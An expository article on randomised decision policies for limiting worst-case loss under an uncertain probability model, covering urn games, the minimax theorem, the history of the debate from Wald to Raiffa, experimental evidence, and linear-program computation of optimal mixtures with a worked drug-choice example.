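# Randomised policies for limiting worst-case harm when the model is uncertain

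## What a randomised policy is and what worst-case harm means

A randomised policy, sometimes called a "stochastic policy", is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action and then selects one by chance, for instance with a coin or a random number generator. Statisticians, economists and engineers study such rules because a deterministic rule computed from a wrong description of the world can fail in the same way every time. Spreading the choice over several actions can limit the damage, but it can also spoil a choice that was already good, so a designer needs to know which case she is in.

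### The two-colour urn

*“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) illustrates the idea with a small game. An urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and then draws a ball without looking. She loses a dollar if the ball is the colour she named and wins a dollar if it isn't.

If she names red and every ball in the urn is red, she is certain to lose. The same is true if she names blue and every ball is blue, so each fixed choice has a worst expected result of −$1. If she instead tosses a fair coin and names red on heads and blue on tails, she has an even chance of naming the colour of whichever ball is drawn. Her expected result is then zero for every possible urn, the same as if she knew that half the balls were red.

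The algebra is short. Let p be the probability with which she names red and q the share of red balls. The ball matches her colour with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Her expected result in dollars is the probability of a mismatch minus the probability of a match, which simplifies to −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). For any given p this is a straight line in q, so its lowest point lies at one end: an all-red urn or an all-blue one. If p is above one half, the all-red urn is the worst and gives −(2p − 1). If p is below one half, the all-blue urn is the worst and gives −(1 − 2p). A single expression covers both cases:

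−2|p − 1/2|

The worst expected result is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals zero because the factor (2p − 1) is zero and the composition of the urn has no effect. A slightly unfair coin lowers it only a little, to −0.2 at 60:40, but a 90:10 coin lowers it to −0.8.

But tossing the coin can also reduce a player's average winnings. If the urn is all blue, a player who always names red wins a dollar every time, and tossing the coin lowers her average to zero.

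### The terms, with small examples

From here on results count as losses: 1 for a lost dollar, −1 for a dollar won, so that lower is better.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. With two urns on the table, marked A and B, "name red at A and blue at B" is a policy. "Name red with probability 0.5 at A and 0.2 at B" is a *randomised policy*. Those probabilities are its *mixture*, and the random event that settles which colour the player actually names is the *draw*. (The draw is thus the coin toss, never the taking of the ball.)

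A *model* is a description of how actions lead to outcomes that someone uses to compute a policy. For example, "70 per cent of the balls are red" is a model of the urn. Under this model, naming red has an expected loss of 0.4, and naming blue has an expected loss of −0.4.

The *uncertainty set*, which Delage and colleagues call the ambiguity set, contains all the models the designer is unwilling to rule out. The *worst-case expected loss* of a policy is its loss averaged over draws and chance events, under whichever model in that set makes the average highest. Whether the coin is the better choice depends on which models the set contains. In the original game it contains every share of red from 0 to 100 per cent. If the player can narrow this to between 40 and 70 per cent, naming blue has a worst-case expected loss of 0.2, so the coin, at zero, is still better. If she can narrow it to between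 60 and 90 per cent, naming blue has a worst-case expected loss of −0.2. She then wins on average under every model in the set, and the coin is worse.

*Regret* is the loss suffered minus the loss of the best choice. The best choice can mean the best in hindsight. If a player named red and drew a red ball, she lost 1, whereas naming blue would have given −1, so her regret is 2. It can also mean the choice with the lowest expected loss under the true model. If 70 per cent of the balls are red, the expected loss is 0 for the coin and −0.4 for naming blue, so the coin's regret is 0.4. Over all possible urns, the largest regret of this second kind is 2 for a fixed colour and 1 for the coin. The coin is better on this measure too, but no mixture can reduce the largest regret below 1.

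*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. With the fair coin, half of all outcomes lose a dollar and half win one. The worst 80 per cent of outcomes include all the losses (50 per cent) and some of the wins (30 per cent), so the CVaR at that level is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 dollars.

Delage and colleagues also give an example without the symmetry of the urn's two choices, so any benefit from randomising in it cannot be due to symmetry. A manager must pick one of five projects, each with a low and a high value at nominal odds of 50:50. Project 1 is safe (0.45 or 0.59 million dollars), and project 5 is risky (−0.51 or 6.62 million). The odds may be wrong, but the total error is limited, so either one project's odds can be off by the full margin or several can be off by part of it. For projects 3, 4 and 5, the full margin is enough to make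 the low value certain.

A manager who commits to one project has to reckon with the whole error falling on it, and the best expected value she can secure is 0.50 million. If she picks projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent, she secures 1.48 million. The error can now ruin only one of the three in full, and whichever it ruins, her average drops by roughly the same amount, a little over 0.8 million. (The paper attributes the 0.50 to project 5. This looks like a slip: by its own formula project 5 can fall to −0.51, and 0.50 is the figure for the safe project 1.)

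### Three quantities behind one phrase

"Worst-case harm" can mean the expected loss under the worst model, the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes, or the loss in the single worst outcome. A policy can do well on one of these measures and bring no improvement on another.

In the two-colour game, choosing the colour by coin toss lowers the probability of losing a dollar under the worst model from 1 to one half, and the expected loss from one dollar to zero. The worst outcome is still a lost dollar. The average loss over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes is also still a dollar, because half of all outcomes with the coin are losses.

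*“Dice”-sion Making under Uncertainty*, a set of talk slides by Wiesemann, Delage and Kuhn (2017), extends the game to an urn with K colours. A player who names each colour with probability 1/K loses with probability 1/K, whatever the urn contains. With ten colours, the player loses one round in ten, which is rare enough to lower the average loss over the worst 20 per cent of rounds as well.

| Game and policy | Expected loss, worst model | Average loss, worst 20% of outcomes, worst model | Single worst outcome |
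|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, fixed choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two colours, fair coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten colours, fixed choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten colours, equal probabilities | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The last column never changes, and the same is true outside the urn example. The worst outcome of a mixture is the worst outcome of any action in it, so no mixture can have a better worst outcome than the best fixed action. Ruling out an outcome entirely requires removing every action that can lead to it. Randomising over the remaining actions can only make their bad outcomes less likely under the models where those outcomes would otherwise be most likely. For irreversible harm, this may not be enough, and an average of zero then poorly describes what the player faces.

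### Where the randomness sits

In the urn game the randomness sits in the choice of action. Engineers also put it in two other places, with different effects.

Someone training a robot in a simulator may vary friction and weight at random between practice runs, but the resulting policy can still be fully deterministic. In the urn game, this would be like practising on a thousand randomly filled urns and then always naming red, which still has a worst-case expected loss of 1. Good training conditions may well produce a better policy, but they don't guarantee the limit on worst-case expected loss that flipping a coin does.

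Someone who runs a trained image classifier may add random noise to its inputs, for example by making many noisy copies of each picture and taking a majority vote over the classifier's answers. The vote makes the final answer nearly fixed. If the system classifies only one noisy copy, the noise makes its output random too, so it follows a randomised policy whose probabilities nobody has chosen.

### The minimax theorem

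The reasoning about the urn is an instance of a general result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem. It concerns games between two players in which one side's loss is the other side's gain and each side has finitely many options. If both may use mixtures, it makes no difference to the expected loss which of them has to announce a mixture first. Write p for the player's mixture over actions, q for the other side's mixture over its options (here, the models), and L(p, q) for the player's expected loss. Then

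`min_p max_q L(p, q) = max_q min_p L(p, q)`

On the left, the player commits to p first and then faces the worst q; on the right, she chooses p after seeing q. In the urn game L(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where an urn with a share q of red balls is equivalent to a mixture of the all-red and all-blue urns. If she commits first, her best p is one half and her expected loss is 0. If whoever fills the urn commits first, the most damaging urn is half red, and her expected loss is also 0.

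The equality fails without mixtures. A player who must announce a fixed colour before an opponent fills the urn loses a dollar, while a player who first learns that the urn is all red wins a dollar. Allowing mixtures removes this two-dollar difference.

The right-hand side can also be used to check that a policy is optimal. Every policy has an expected loss of zero against the half-red urn, so no policy can have a worst-case expected loss below zero. The fair coin reaches this bound, so no other policy can improve on its worst-case expected loss.

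Randomising helps only if the other side cannot see the outcome of the randomisation before acting, though it may know the probabilities. Delage and colleagues ensure this by assuming a randomisation device that is independent of every uncertain fact in the problem. If the person filling the urn could watch the coin land and then choose the balls, the player would again be certain to lose.

### From von Neumann to Raiffa's coin

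Von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928. According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, an article on the theorem's history, the French mathematician Émile Borel had posed the problem and also communicated von Neumann's first announcement to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Von Neumann gave a completely different proof in 1944, in the first coherent book on game theory. In *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, Kjeldsen (2001) argues that in 1928 von Neumann did not yet see the result as part of the theory of linear inequalities. Later methods for computing mixtures rely on that connection.

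The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea from parlour games to decisions without an opponent. He first outlined a theory of decision rules without randomisation in 1939 and recognised the link to games in 1945. The mature version, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), starts from an experimenter who knows only that the probability distribution behind her data belongs to a given class. That class is effectively an uncertainty set. One of his examples is an inspector who has to accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after testing a few of them, without knowing the share of defectives. Wald measured a decision rule by its risk, meaning its expected loss plus the expected cost of the experiment. He also allowed the rule to be random, so that at each stage the experimenter picks a probability distribution over decisions and a "chance mechanism" selects one.

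Wald then cast the problem as a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the rule. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know its choice. He added that the mathematics is still useful to people who reject that attitude. He also didn't think randomisation was always necessary. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (1951), proved that with finitely many candidate distributions, all of them continuous, any randomised rule has a deterministic rule that matches it, roughly because continuous data already contain enough randomness.

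The urns came from a different debate, about whether a rational person assigns a probability to every event. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has an unknown ratio of red to black, and the other has exactly 50 of each. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earns a prize of, say, 100 dollars. Most people he asked preferred to bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour was red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies believing that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one.

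Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that such people were overlooking the option of flipping a coin. As Saito (2014) explains in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, a player who bets on red in the unknown urn if the coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails, has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. The known urn offers the same chance, so she has no reason to prefer it. Ellsberg had anticipated this point in a footnote to his article, which mentions that people who may choose their colour freely could flip a coin, as in some of Raiffa's experiments with students. The argument has been in dispute since at least 1963, when William Fellner published a reply.

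Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, sharpened the comparison by removing one winning ball from the known urn. A bet on white from that urn wins with probability 49 per cent, while tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on from the unknown urn wins with probability 50 per cent. The experimenters offered the coin toss as a ready-made option and placed the bet themselves, so that nobody could toss and then change their mind. Of 54 people, 26 per cent chose the coin and 37 per cent chose the inferior white bet. Among 48 others who first watched a short video of Raiffa's reasoning, 67 per cent chose the coin and 29 per cent still bet on white. The samples are small, but the large shift suggests that many people pass over the coin because they have not thought of its effect.

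Specialists were also slow to use randomisation. Delage and colleagues observe that research on optimising against the worst distribution had looked almost exclusively at fixed decisions, with the notable exception of work on sequential decision problems.

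## Deciding whether randomising can reduce the harm

The coin works in the two-colour urn because that game has several convenient features, and many real decisions lack at least one of them. Four questions help a designer find out whether a draw could help in her own case. It saves work to ask them in this order:

1. Is the probability model itself uncertain? If she knows the odds, or is content to act on a single estimate of them, a draw brings no gain under most of the usual criteria.
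2. Does nature, or an opponent, settle the model without seeing the draw? If the model can respond to the draw, a mixture protects her no better than the best action in it.
3. Which criterion does she use? A mixture can lower the worst-case expected loss, sometimes the average of the tail, and never the single worst outcome.
4. Can she blend the options instead of drawing one of them, for instance by splitting a budget? A blend often gives the same protection with less spread.

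Delage and colleagues prove theorems about known and uncertain odds, criteria and blending, but they assume that the random draw is independent of everything uncertain. Much of the argument among economists is about when that assumption is reasonable.

### When the odds are known

Suppose option A has an expected loss of a and option B an expected loss of b. Choosing A with probability p and B otherwise gives an expected loss of pa + (1 − p)b. This lies between a and b, so it is never below the smaller of the two. Randomising cannot raise expected utility above that of the better option either, because expected utility is the same kind of average, taken after converting each outcome into a measure of how good or bad it is.

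CVaR is not a plain average, but Delage and colleagues show that a draw cannot lower it either. For the worst fraction β of outcomes,

`CVaR = min over s of [ s + E[max(loss − s, 0)] / β ]`

where the best threshold s is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. For any fixed s, the bracket for a mixture is the weighted average of the brackets for A and B. But A and B each have their own best s, while the mixture has only one s for both. Its CVaR is therefore at least the weighted average of the two, and it can be higher.

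The paper has a small example of this. Option A loses 1 for certain. Option B loses nothing with probability 75 per cent and loses 2 with probability 25 per cent. The worst half of A's outcomes averages 1. So does the worst half of B's, since it contains a quarter of all outcomes at 2 and another quarter at 0. If a fair coin decides between them, the loss is 2 with probability 12.5 per cent, 1 with probability 50 per cent and 0 otherwise. The worst half now averages

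(0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1)/0.5 = 1.25

B's tail risk was 1 only because harmless outcomes made up half of its tail. Tossing a coin between A and B replaces those outcomes in the tail with A's certain losses, so someone who did it to be safe would raise her tail risk by a quarter.

Value-at-risk is the loss that outcomes exceed with no more than a stated probability, say 5 per cent. If the losses from A and B each exceed some level more often than that, so do the losses from every mixture of them, so randomising can't reduce value-at-risk below that of the better option. Randomising doesn't help under criteria that add a penalty for variance or standard deviation to the expected loss either, because switching at random between options with different means adds variance.

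One exception is the mean semi-variance, which penalises the average squared shortfall below the mean and gives credit for a higher mean. Delage and colleagues apply it to their five projects with odds known to be 50:50. The best single choice is project 2, which returns either 0.04 or 1.79 million dollars and has a risk score of −0.53, where lower is better. Choosing project 1 with probability 81 per cent and project 4 (−0.10 or 5.39 million dollars) with probability 19 per cent lowers the score to −0.69.

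Some of this improvement comes from measuring against a lower mean. Project 4's low value is still −0.10 million, but that is 2.75 million below project 4's own mean and only 1.02 million below the mixture's mean. A designer who finds that randomising helps under a criterion of this kind should check that it reduces something she cares about. This check is needed even if the criterion satisfies the usual axioms for a risk measure, because the mean semi-deviation, a close relative of this criterion, can satisfy all of them and still favour randomising.

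A person may also know the odds but be unsure how to value the outcomes. Loseto and Lucia's *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (2023) studies someone with several utility functions who judges every action by whichever function gives it the lowest value. Suppose one action is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, and another is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Each action has a lowest value of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin is worth one half under both functions. The first question on the list should therefore cover doubts about values as well as probabilities. Loseto and Lucia also prove that a person with two utility functions never needs to mix more than two actions.

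### Whether the model can respond to the draw

Raiffa argues for the coin by considering the ball first. Whichever colour is drawn, the coin gives an even chance of having bet on it. Saito objects that one can just as naturally consider the coin first. If it lands heads, the player holds a bet on red from an urn she knows nothing about, and if tails, a bet on the other colour from the same urn. She dislikes both bets, so on this view the coin has removed none of the uncertainty.

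In the two-colour game the two views give different numbers. Write L(red, q) and L(blue, q) for the expected losses from naming each colour when the share of red balls is q:

`max_q [ ½ L(red, q) + ½ L(blue, q) ] = 0`

`½ max_q L(red, q) + ½ max_q L(blue, q) = 1`

The first line uses the same urn for both faces of the coin, and no urn gives an average worse than zero. The second line allows a different urn for each face, all red after heads and all blue after tails. The second line is also a weighted average of the worst cases of the separate actions, so when the worst case is calculated this way, no mixture can beat the best action in it.

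Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, illustrate the same reversal with a bet that pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. The bet is as good as a plain bet on the coin if the ball's colour is determined before the coin is tossed, but no better than a bet on red if the coin is tossed first. Standard theory assumes the first order. Monet and Vergopoulos build a theory on the second, but they consider the two equally plausible in general and say the right choice depends on the application.

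Saito leaves the matter to the individual. His model has a parameter δ, between 0 and 1, for how far a person believes that her own randomising removes the uncertainty. Let w be the width of the range of probabilities that she considers possible for red, and suppose that she has no preference between the colours. To bet on an urn with known even odds instead of the unknown one, she will give up at most this fraction of the prize:

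(1 − δ)w/2

With a prize of $100 and a range from 40 to 60 per cent, that comes to $10 if δ is 0, $5 if δ is 0.5 and nothing if δ is 1, assuming each dollar is equally valuable to her. If she has a single probability in mind, w is 0 and the order makes no difference.

Nature may also move in two steps. In Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), it picks a scenario before the person moves and settles the exact probabilities within that scenario afterwards. Randomising may then remove only part of the uncertainty. Suppose somebody has already decided whether an urn will be mostly red (60 to 80 per cent red) or mostly blue (20 to 40 per cent red), but fixes the exact share after hearing which colour the player named. The player wins 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour and loses 1 otherwise. If she always names the same colour, her worst-case expected loss is 0.6.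 If she chooses by tossing a fair coin and the urn is mostly red, then at worst she gains 0.2 on average when she names red and loses 0.6 when she names blue, an average loss of 0.2. The result is the same if the urn is mostly blue. The coin therefore cuts the worst-case expected loss by two thirds, and would cut it to zero if the exact share had also been settled in advance.

For someone who wants to limit an actual loss rather than describe a preference, whether the urn's contents are independent of the toss matters more than which comes first. If a person fills the urn in the evening without hearing the result of the morning's toss, the average loss is still zero, because no single urn is both all red and all blue. The second formula applies when the model can differ between heads and tails, which requires a person or mechanism connecting the model to the toss. It applies to a competitor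 who hears which project the manager drew and then bids against it, but not to the weather, which does not react to a die.

### What an uncertain model changes

Delage and colleagues call a criterion ambiguity-averse if it meets two conditions. It must not penalise an option for having fewer possible distributions of outcomes, and if one option is at least as good as another under every model, it must rank the first at least as high. They prove that any such criterion with some standard properties amounts to judging each option by the model under which it performs worst.

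Their main theorem is that for every such criterion, with one kind of exception, there is some decision problem in which a mixture strictly beats every fixed action. The theorem covers criteria, such as CVaR, that never reward randomising when the odds are known.

The proof uses the urn with K colours, where a player who names each colour with equal probability loses one round in K. As K grows, the chance of winning approaches 1. If small changes in the probabilities change the criterion only slightly, its value for the mixture must approach its value for a certain win, so the mixture scores higher once there are enough colours.

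The single worst outcome fails this continuity condition. With a thousand colours, the player loses one round in a thousand and her worst outcome is a lost dollar, as it still is with a million colours. The worst outcome jumps to a dollar won only in the limit, where she cannot lose, so no finite number of colours is enough.

The theorem guarantees only that a mixture helps in some problem, and for tail measures that problem may have to be large. In the urn with K colours, randomising improves the average over the worst fraction β of outcomes only when K is greater than 1/β. This requires at least six colours for the worst 20 per cent and at least 101 for the worst 1 per cent. For a designer worried about a one-in-a-hundred disaster, randomising over five actions therefore does not improve this measure if each of the five actions is certain to fail under some model.

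| Criterion | Known odds | Uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | No gain | Gain possible, even with two actions |
| CVaR or value-at-risk, worst fraction β | No gain, and CVaR can rise | Gain possible; in the urn, with more than 1/β colours |
| Mean semi-variance | Gain possible | Gain possible |
| Single worst outcome | No gain | No gain |

### The five projects worked through

The manager who must pick one of five projects shows how a mixture earns its advantage when the options are unequal. The odds are nominally 50:50, and with the error the probability of project i's low value is

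`1/2 + min(0.3 μ_i, 1/2) · z_i`

where μ_i is the project's expected value at even odds, in millions of dollars, and z_i is the part of the total error that falls on it. The sizes of the z_i add up to at most 1. The next table, computed from these figures, shows what happens if the whole error falls on one project.

| Project | Low value | High value | Expected value at even odds | Largest drop | Worst-case expected value |
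|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | 1.78 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | 2.75 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | 3.57 | −0.51 |

The best single project secures 0.50 million. If the manager uses the mixture of 47, 30 and 23 per cent on projects 3, 4 and 5, her expected value at even odds is 2.31 million. An error that falls entirely on one project lowers this by that project's drop times its probability in the mixture, which is about 0.83 million for project 3 (0.47 × 1.78) and about 0.82 million for each of projects 4 and 5. Splitting the error between projects lowers it no further than putting it all on project 3, so she secures 2.31 − 0.83 = 1.48 million.

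Precision isn't essential. Picking each of the three with probability one third secures about 1.29 million, which is most of the gain.

To confirm that 1.48 million is the best she can do, we need only one allowed model under which no policy does better. Suppose the low values of projects 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of about 57, 71 and 72 per cent, which uses up the whole error allowance. All three projects then have an expected value of 1.48 million and the other two have lower expected values, so no policy, randomised or not, can exceed 1.48 million.

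If the odds really are even, this protection costs the manager about 0.75 million on average, since project 5 alone would have brought her 3.06 million. Randomising also makes her worst possible outcome worse. Project 1 always returns at least 0.45 million, but the mixture may select project 5, which can lose 0.51 million. If such a loss would ruin the firm, she should choose project 1 without randomising.

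### Whether the options can be blended

If the rules of the urn game allowed it, a player could put half a dollar on each colour. She would then win half a dollar and lose half a dollar in every round. Her expected result would be zero, as with the coin, but she would never lose a dollar.

Delage and colleagues prove more generally that, under a convex risk criterion, blending two options in given proportions is at least as good as drawing one of them with those proportions as probabilities. A criterion is convex if a blend of two positions never has a higher risk than the weighted average of their risks. If every blend is available, the best blend is therefore at least as good as the best randomised policy. This holds both with known odds and under ambiguity-averse criteria, so an uncertain model alone does not make randomising worthwhile. If the manager could buy 47, 30 and 23 per cent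 of the three projects, she would secure the same 1.48 million with less spread in her results.

The condition is strict because it requires an option between two others, with outcomes that match or improve on the average of theirs. A driver who can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right gains nothing by steering between the two. Many planning problems also have options that cannot be blended, and Delage and colleagues name hospital admissions, vehicle routing and the siting of facilities as candidates for randomising. They leave to further research whether the theoretical advantage is worth having in such applications.

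### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would object at the first question. She assigns a probability to every model in the uncertainty set (her prior) and averages over the models to get a single set of odds. Under those odds, randomising cannot lower her expected loss below that of her best fixed choice. If she expects 60 per cent of the balls to be red, she names blue, for an expected loss of −0.2. By her reckoning, tossing a coin to choose the colour would be 20 cents a round worse.

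The reply is that her −0.2 depends on her prior, while the coin's zero holds for every urn. If the balls turn out to be all blue, she loses a dollar each time and the coin still breaks even on average. So the disagreement is about how much reason she has to trust her prior. Someone with good records of past urns should use them, as a worst-case designer would by narrowing the uncertainty set. Someone who picked 60 per cent for lack of anything better has less reason to trust that figure.

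The two camps also disagree less than the argument suggests. Kuzmics and colleagues point to a result that Kuzmics derived in 2017 from Wald's work on decision rules. If people can randomise and will stick to the outcome, any choices they make that fit the standard theories of ambiguity aversion also fit some prior. In the project example, that prior puts the odds against projects 3, 4 and 5 at about 57, 71 and 72 per cent. A manager who believes those odds finds the three projects equally good, so she neither objects to the mixture nor needs it. Her prior gives her no reason to prefer 47, 30 and 23 per cent to any other split, but the worst-case argument does, because those proportions protect her if the odds are different.

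A committed Bayesian will not find this fully satisfying, because the "belief" comes from working backwards from the payoffs of the five projects. If project 5's high value were larger, the belief that supports the best mixture would change, although nobody would have learned anything about the odds.

### Wanting to deviate after the draw

After the draw, the person who ordered it may no longer want to follow the result. Delage and colleagues show this with the mean semi-variance example. The mixture of projects 1 and 4 scores −0.69, but after the draw the manager faces project 1 at −0.52 or project 4 at 1.13. Project 2, at −0.53, now looks better than either.

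The problem is worse with uncertain odds. Suppose the draw selects project 5. Under its worst model, project 5 has an expected value of −0.51 million, compared with 0.50 million for project 1. Projects 3 and 4 also lose to project 1 in this comparison. A manager who reconsiders after every draw will therefore always end up with project 1, and her policy secures 0.50 million instead of 1.48 million. In the urn game, as Kuzmics and colleagues observe, an ambiguity-averse player who has seen the coin land may want to keep tossing it without end. Saito adds the more ordinary case of a person who slightly prefers red and balks at betting on black when the coin selects it.

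Delage and colleagues propose commitment devices. The manager could have a third party make the draw and carry out the result, sign a contract that fines her for deviating, or stake her reputation on the policy by announcing it in advance. They accept that some people will reject any criterion under which randomising can help because of the inconsistency. They reply that academics and practitioners routinely use many such criteria, and that anyone who does so without considering mixtures may be giving up performance.

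Another objection to deviating is that the draw gives the manager no information about the projects, so her uncertainty set doesn't change. The guarantee of 1.48 million applied to the policy of following the draw. If she overrules the draw whenever she dislikes it, she is following a different policy with a lower guarantee.

Economists who study choice over time have made a related argument against randomising. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey showed in a 2014 paper, according to Saito, that a dynamically consistent person (roughly, one who still wants to carry out her plan when the time comes) has no preference for randomising. On that view, unless something binds her to the result of the draw, the manager has to choose between preferring to randomise and having preferences that stay the same after the draw.

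### Whether people randomise on purpose

Experiments on people's choices provide evidence about whether people understand a mixture, want one, and are likely to carry it out, but they cannot establish whether a mixture reduces harm.

People vary their answers when they know the odds. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) had participants choose between the same lotteries several times. Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that 71 per cent chose different lotteries in the same question when the repetitions came one after another, and 90 per cent when they were spread out. Loseto and Lucia read the experiment as evidence of deliberate randomising. They note that hedging and diversification were the main motives, and that models of random preferences or limited rationality could not explain the pattern.

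Adeney's own experiment casts doubt on that reading. In three versions of the task, he asked 900 online participants to divide probability between two lotteries, and then to choose between their mixture and one of the original lotteries. Participants who wanted the mixture should choose it again, while those who were wavering should lean towards the lottery they had favoured the first time. Participants could also skip a question and accept a substitute lottery, which he treated as a sign that they didn't know what they preferred.

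Participants skipped 10 to 15 per cent of the first-stage questions. In about half of the remaining answers, they put all the probability on one lottery. Of the answers that mixed, 75 to 80 per cent fitted wavering and fewer than 15 per cent fitted a real taste for the mixture. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because a much wider range of answers counts as wavering. But Adeney also compared both with what random answers would produce, and found wavering more common than that and a taste for mixtures less common. He cites a similar result from Rehbeck and Stelnicki (2024). When their participants could mix two sums of money, more than 70 per cent of the mixtures gave some probability to the smaller sum, which makes no sense as a hedge.

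The evidence on hedging against unknown odds is more limited. Delage and colleagues list Dominiak and Schnedler (2011) among the studies that found a dislike of randomising. Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment in which a bet on white had a known 49 per cent chance of winning and the coin toss had a 50 per cent chance. Some groups were not offered a coin. In the groups that were, a third party tossed it after the experimenter had drawn the balls.

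Besides the video of Raiffa's reasoning, the experimenters made a second one that described the same bet after the coin has landed. It pointed out that no one can state the chance of winning at that point, whether the coin shows heads or tails. Both videos were accurate, and neither recommended a choice.

| Videos watched | Coin on offer: chose the coin | Coin on offer: chose white | No coin on offer: chose white |
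|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 37% | 45% |
| Starting from the ball | 67% | 29% | 27% |
| Starting from the coin | 41% | 41% | not tested |
| Both | 55% | 23% | 58% |

Each group had between 44 and 60 people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the coin was far more popular among people who heard it described from the side of the ball. This suggests that the order of moves, which theorists dispute, also divides people who don't know about that dispute.

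The last row is the most informative for a designer. After both videos, 58 per cent bet on white when they had no coin, compared with 23 per cent when the experimenters offered to toss one and place the bet. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 per cent of people would welcome a randomising device because they cannot create a random choice and hold themselves to it. They warn that they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The 23 per cent who still chose white are harder to explain. The toss came after the balls, so even theories in which the order of moves matters do not explain why they would prefer a 49 per cent chance to an even one.

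## Computing the best mixture for single and repeated decisions

Once a designer has listed her actions and the models she won't rule out, she makes a table of the expected loss of each action under each model. She can then find the best mixture by solving a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear formulas. Standard software does this quickly, even when the table has thousands of entries.

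### Three drugs and three strains

Suppose a clinic must treat an infection before it knows which of three strains the patient has. It has three drugs and can't combine them. The figures, invented for this example, are expected days of illness.

| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Drug B | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug C | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

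The best fixed choice is drug A, with a worst-case expected loss of 9 days. To find the best mixture, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three drugs and v the largest expected loss. The linear program is:

`minimise v, subject to`

`7a + 10b + 10c ≤ v` (strain 1)

`9a + 7b + 10c ≤ v` (strain 2)

`9a + 10b + 4c ≤ v` (strain 3)

`a + b + c = 1, with a, b and c at least 0`

Each of the first three constraints keeps v at or above the expected loss under one strain, so the smallest possible v is the lowest achievable worst-case expected loss.

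This program is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the clinic uses all three drugs and all three strains give the same expected loss. Because b + c = 1 − a, the first line becomes v = 10 − 3a. The second becomes v = 10 − a − 3b, so b = 2a/3. The third becomes v = 10 − a − 6c, so c = a/3. The three probabilities add up to 2a, which must equal 1, so a = 1/2, b = 1/3 and c = 1/6. The worst-case expected loss is 8.5 days, half a day less than with drug A alone.

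The columns can also represent combinations of strains. If the clinic knows that strain 3 causes at least 20 per cent of infections, it can replace the single-strain columns with the three most extreme combinations this allows: 80 per cent strain 1 and 20 per cent strain 3, 80 per cent strain 2 and 20 per cent strain 3, and strain 3 alone. Every other permitted combination is an average of these three, so its expected loss can't exceed the largest of theirs.

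### Reading the least favourable prior

Along with the mixture, the software returns a *dual value* for each strain, here 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each is the rate at which the worst case rises as every drug becomes slower against that strain. For example, if all three drugs took 0.1 days longer against strain 2, v would rise by 0.05 to 8.55.

The dual values are never negative and add up to 1, so they can also serve as probabilities for the strains. In that role they are the *least favourable prior*, the odds that leave the clinic worst off even if it knows them. Under these odds the expected losses are

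- drug A: 7/4 + 9/2 + 9/4 = 8.5
- drug B: 10/4 + 7/2 + 10/4 = 8.5
- drug C: 10/4 + 10/2 + 4/4 = 8.5

No policy can therefore have a worst case below 8.5 days, so these three sums are enough to check the software's answer.

The prior also helps in deciding what to investigate. An error in the strain 2 figures changes the guarantee twice as much as an equal error in the figures for strain 1 or 3. A model with a dual value of zero has no effect on the guarantee until its losses change enough to make it one of the worst cases.

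### The same table solved for regret

Regret here is the expected loss minus the expected loss of the best drug for the strain. The best drugs for the three strains take 7, 7 and 4 days, so subtracting each number from its strain's column gives the regret table.

| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Drug B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Drug C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

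Running the same linear program on this table gives the *minimax regret* mixture, whose largest regret is as small as possible. It chooses drug A with probability 1/4, drug B with probability 1/6 and drug C with probability 7/12, and its regret is 2.25 days under every strain.

| Policy | Worst-case expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 9 | 5 |
| Always drug C | 10 | 3 |
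| Best mixture for loss (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Best mixture for regret (1/4, 1/6, 7/12) | 9.25 | 2.25 |

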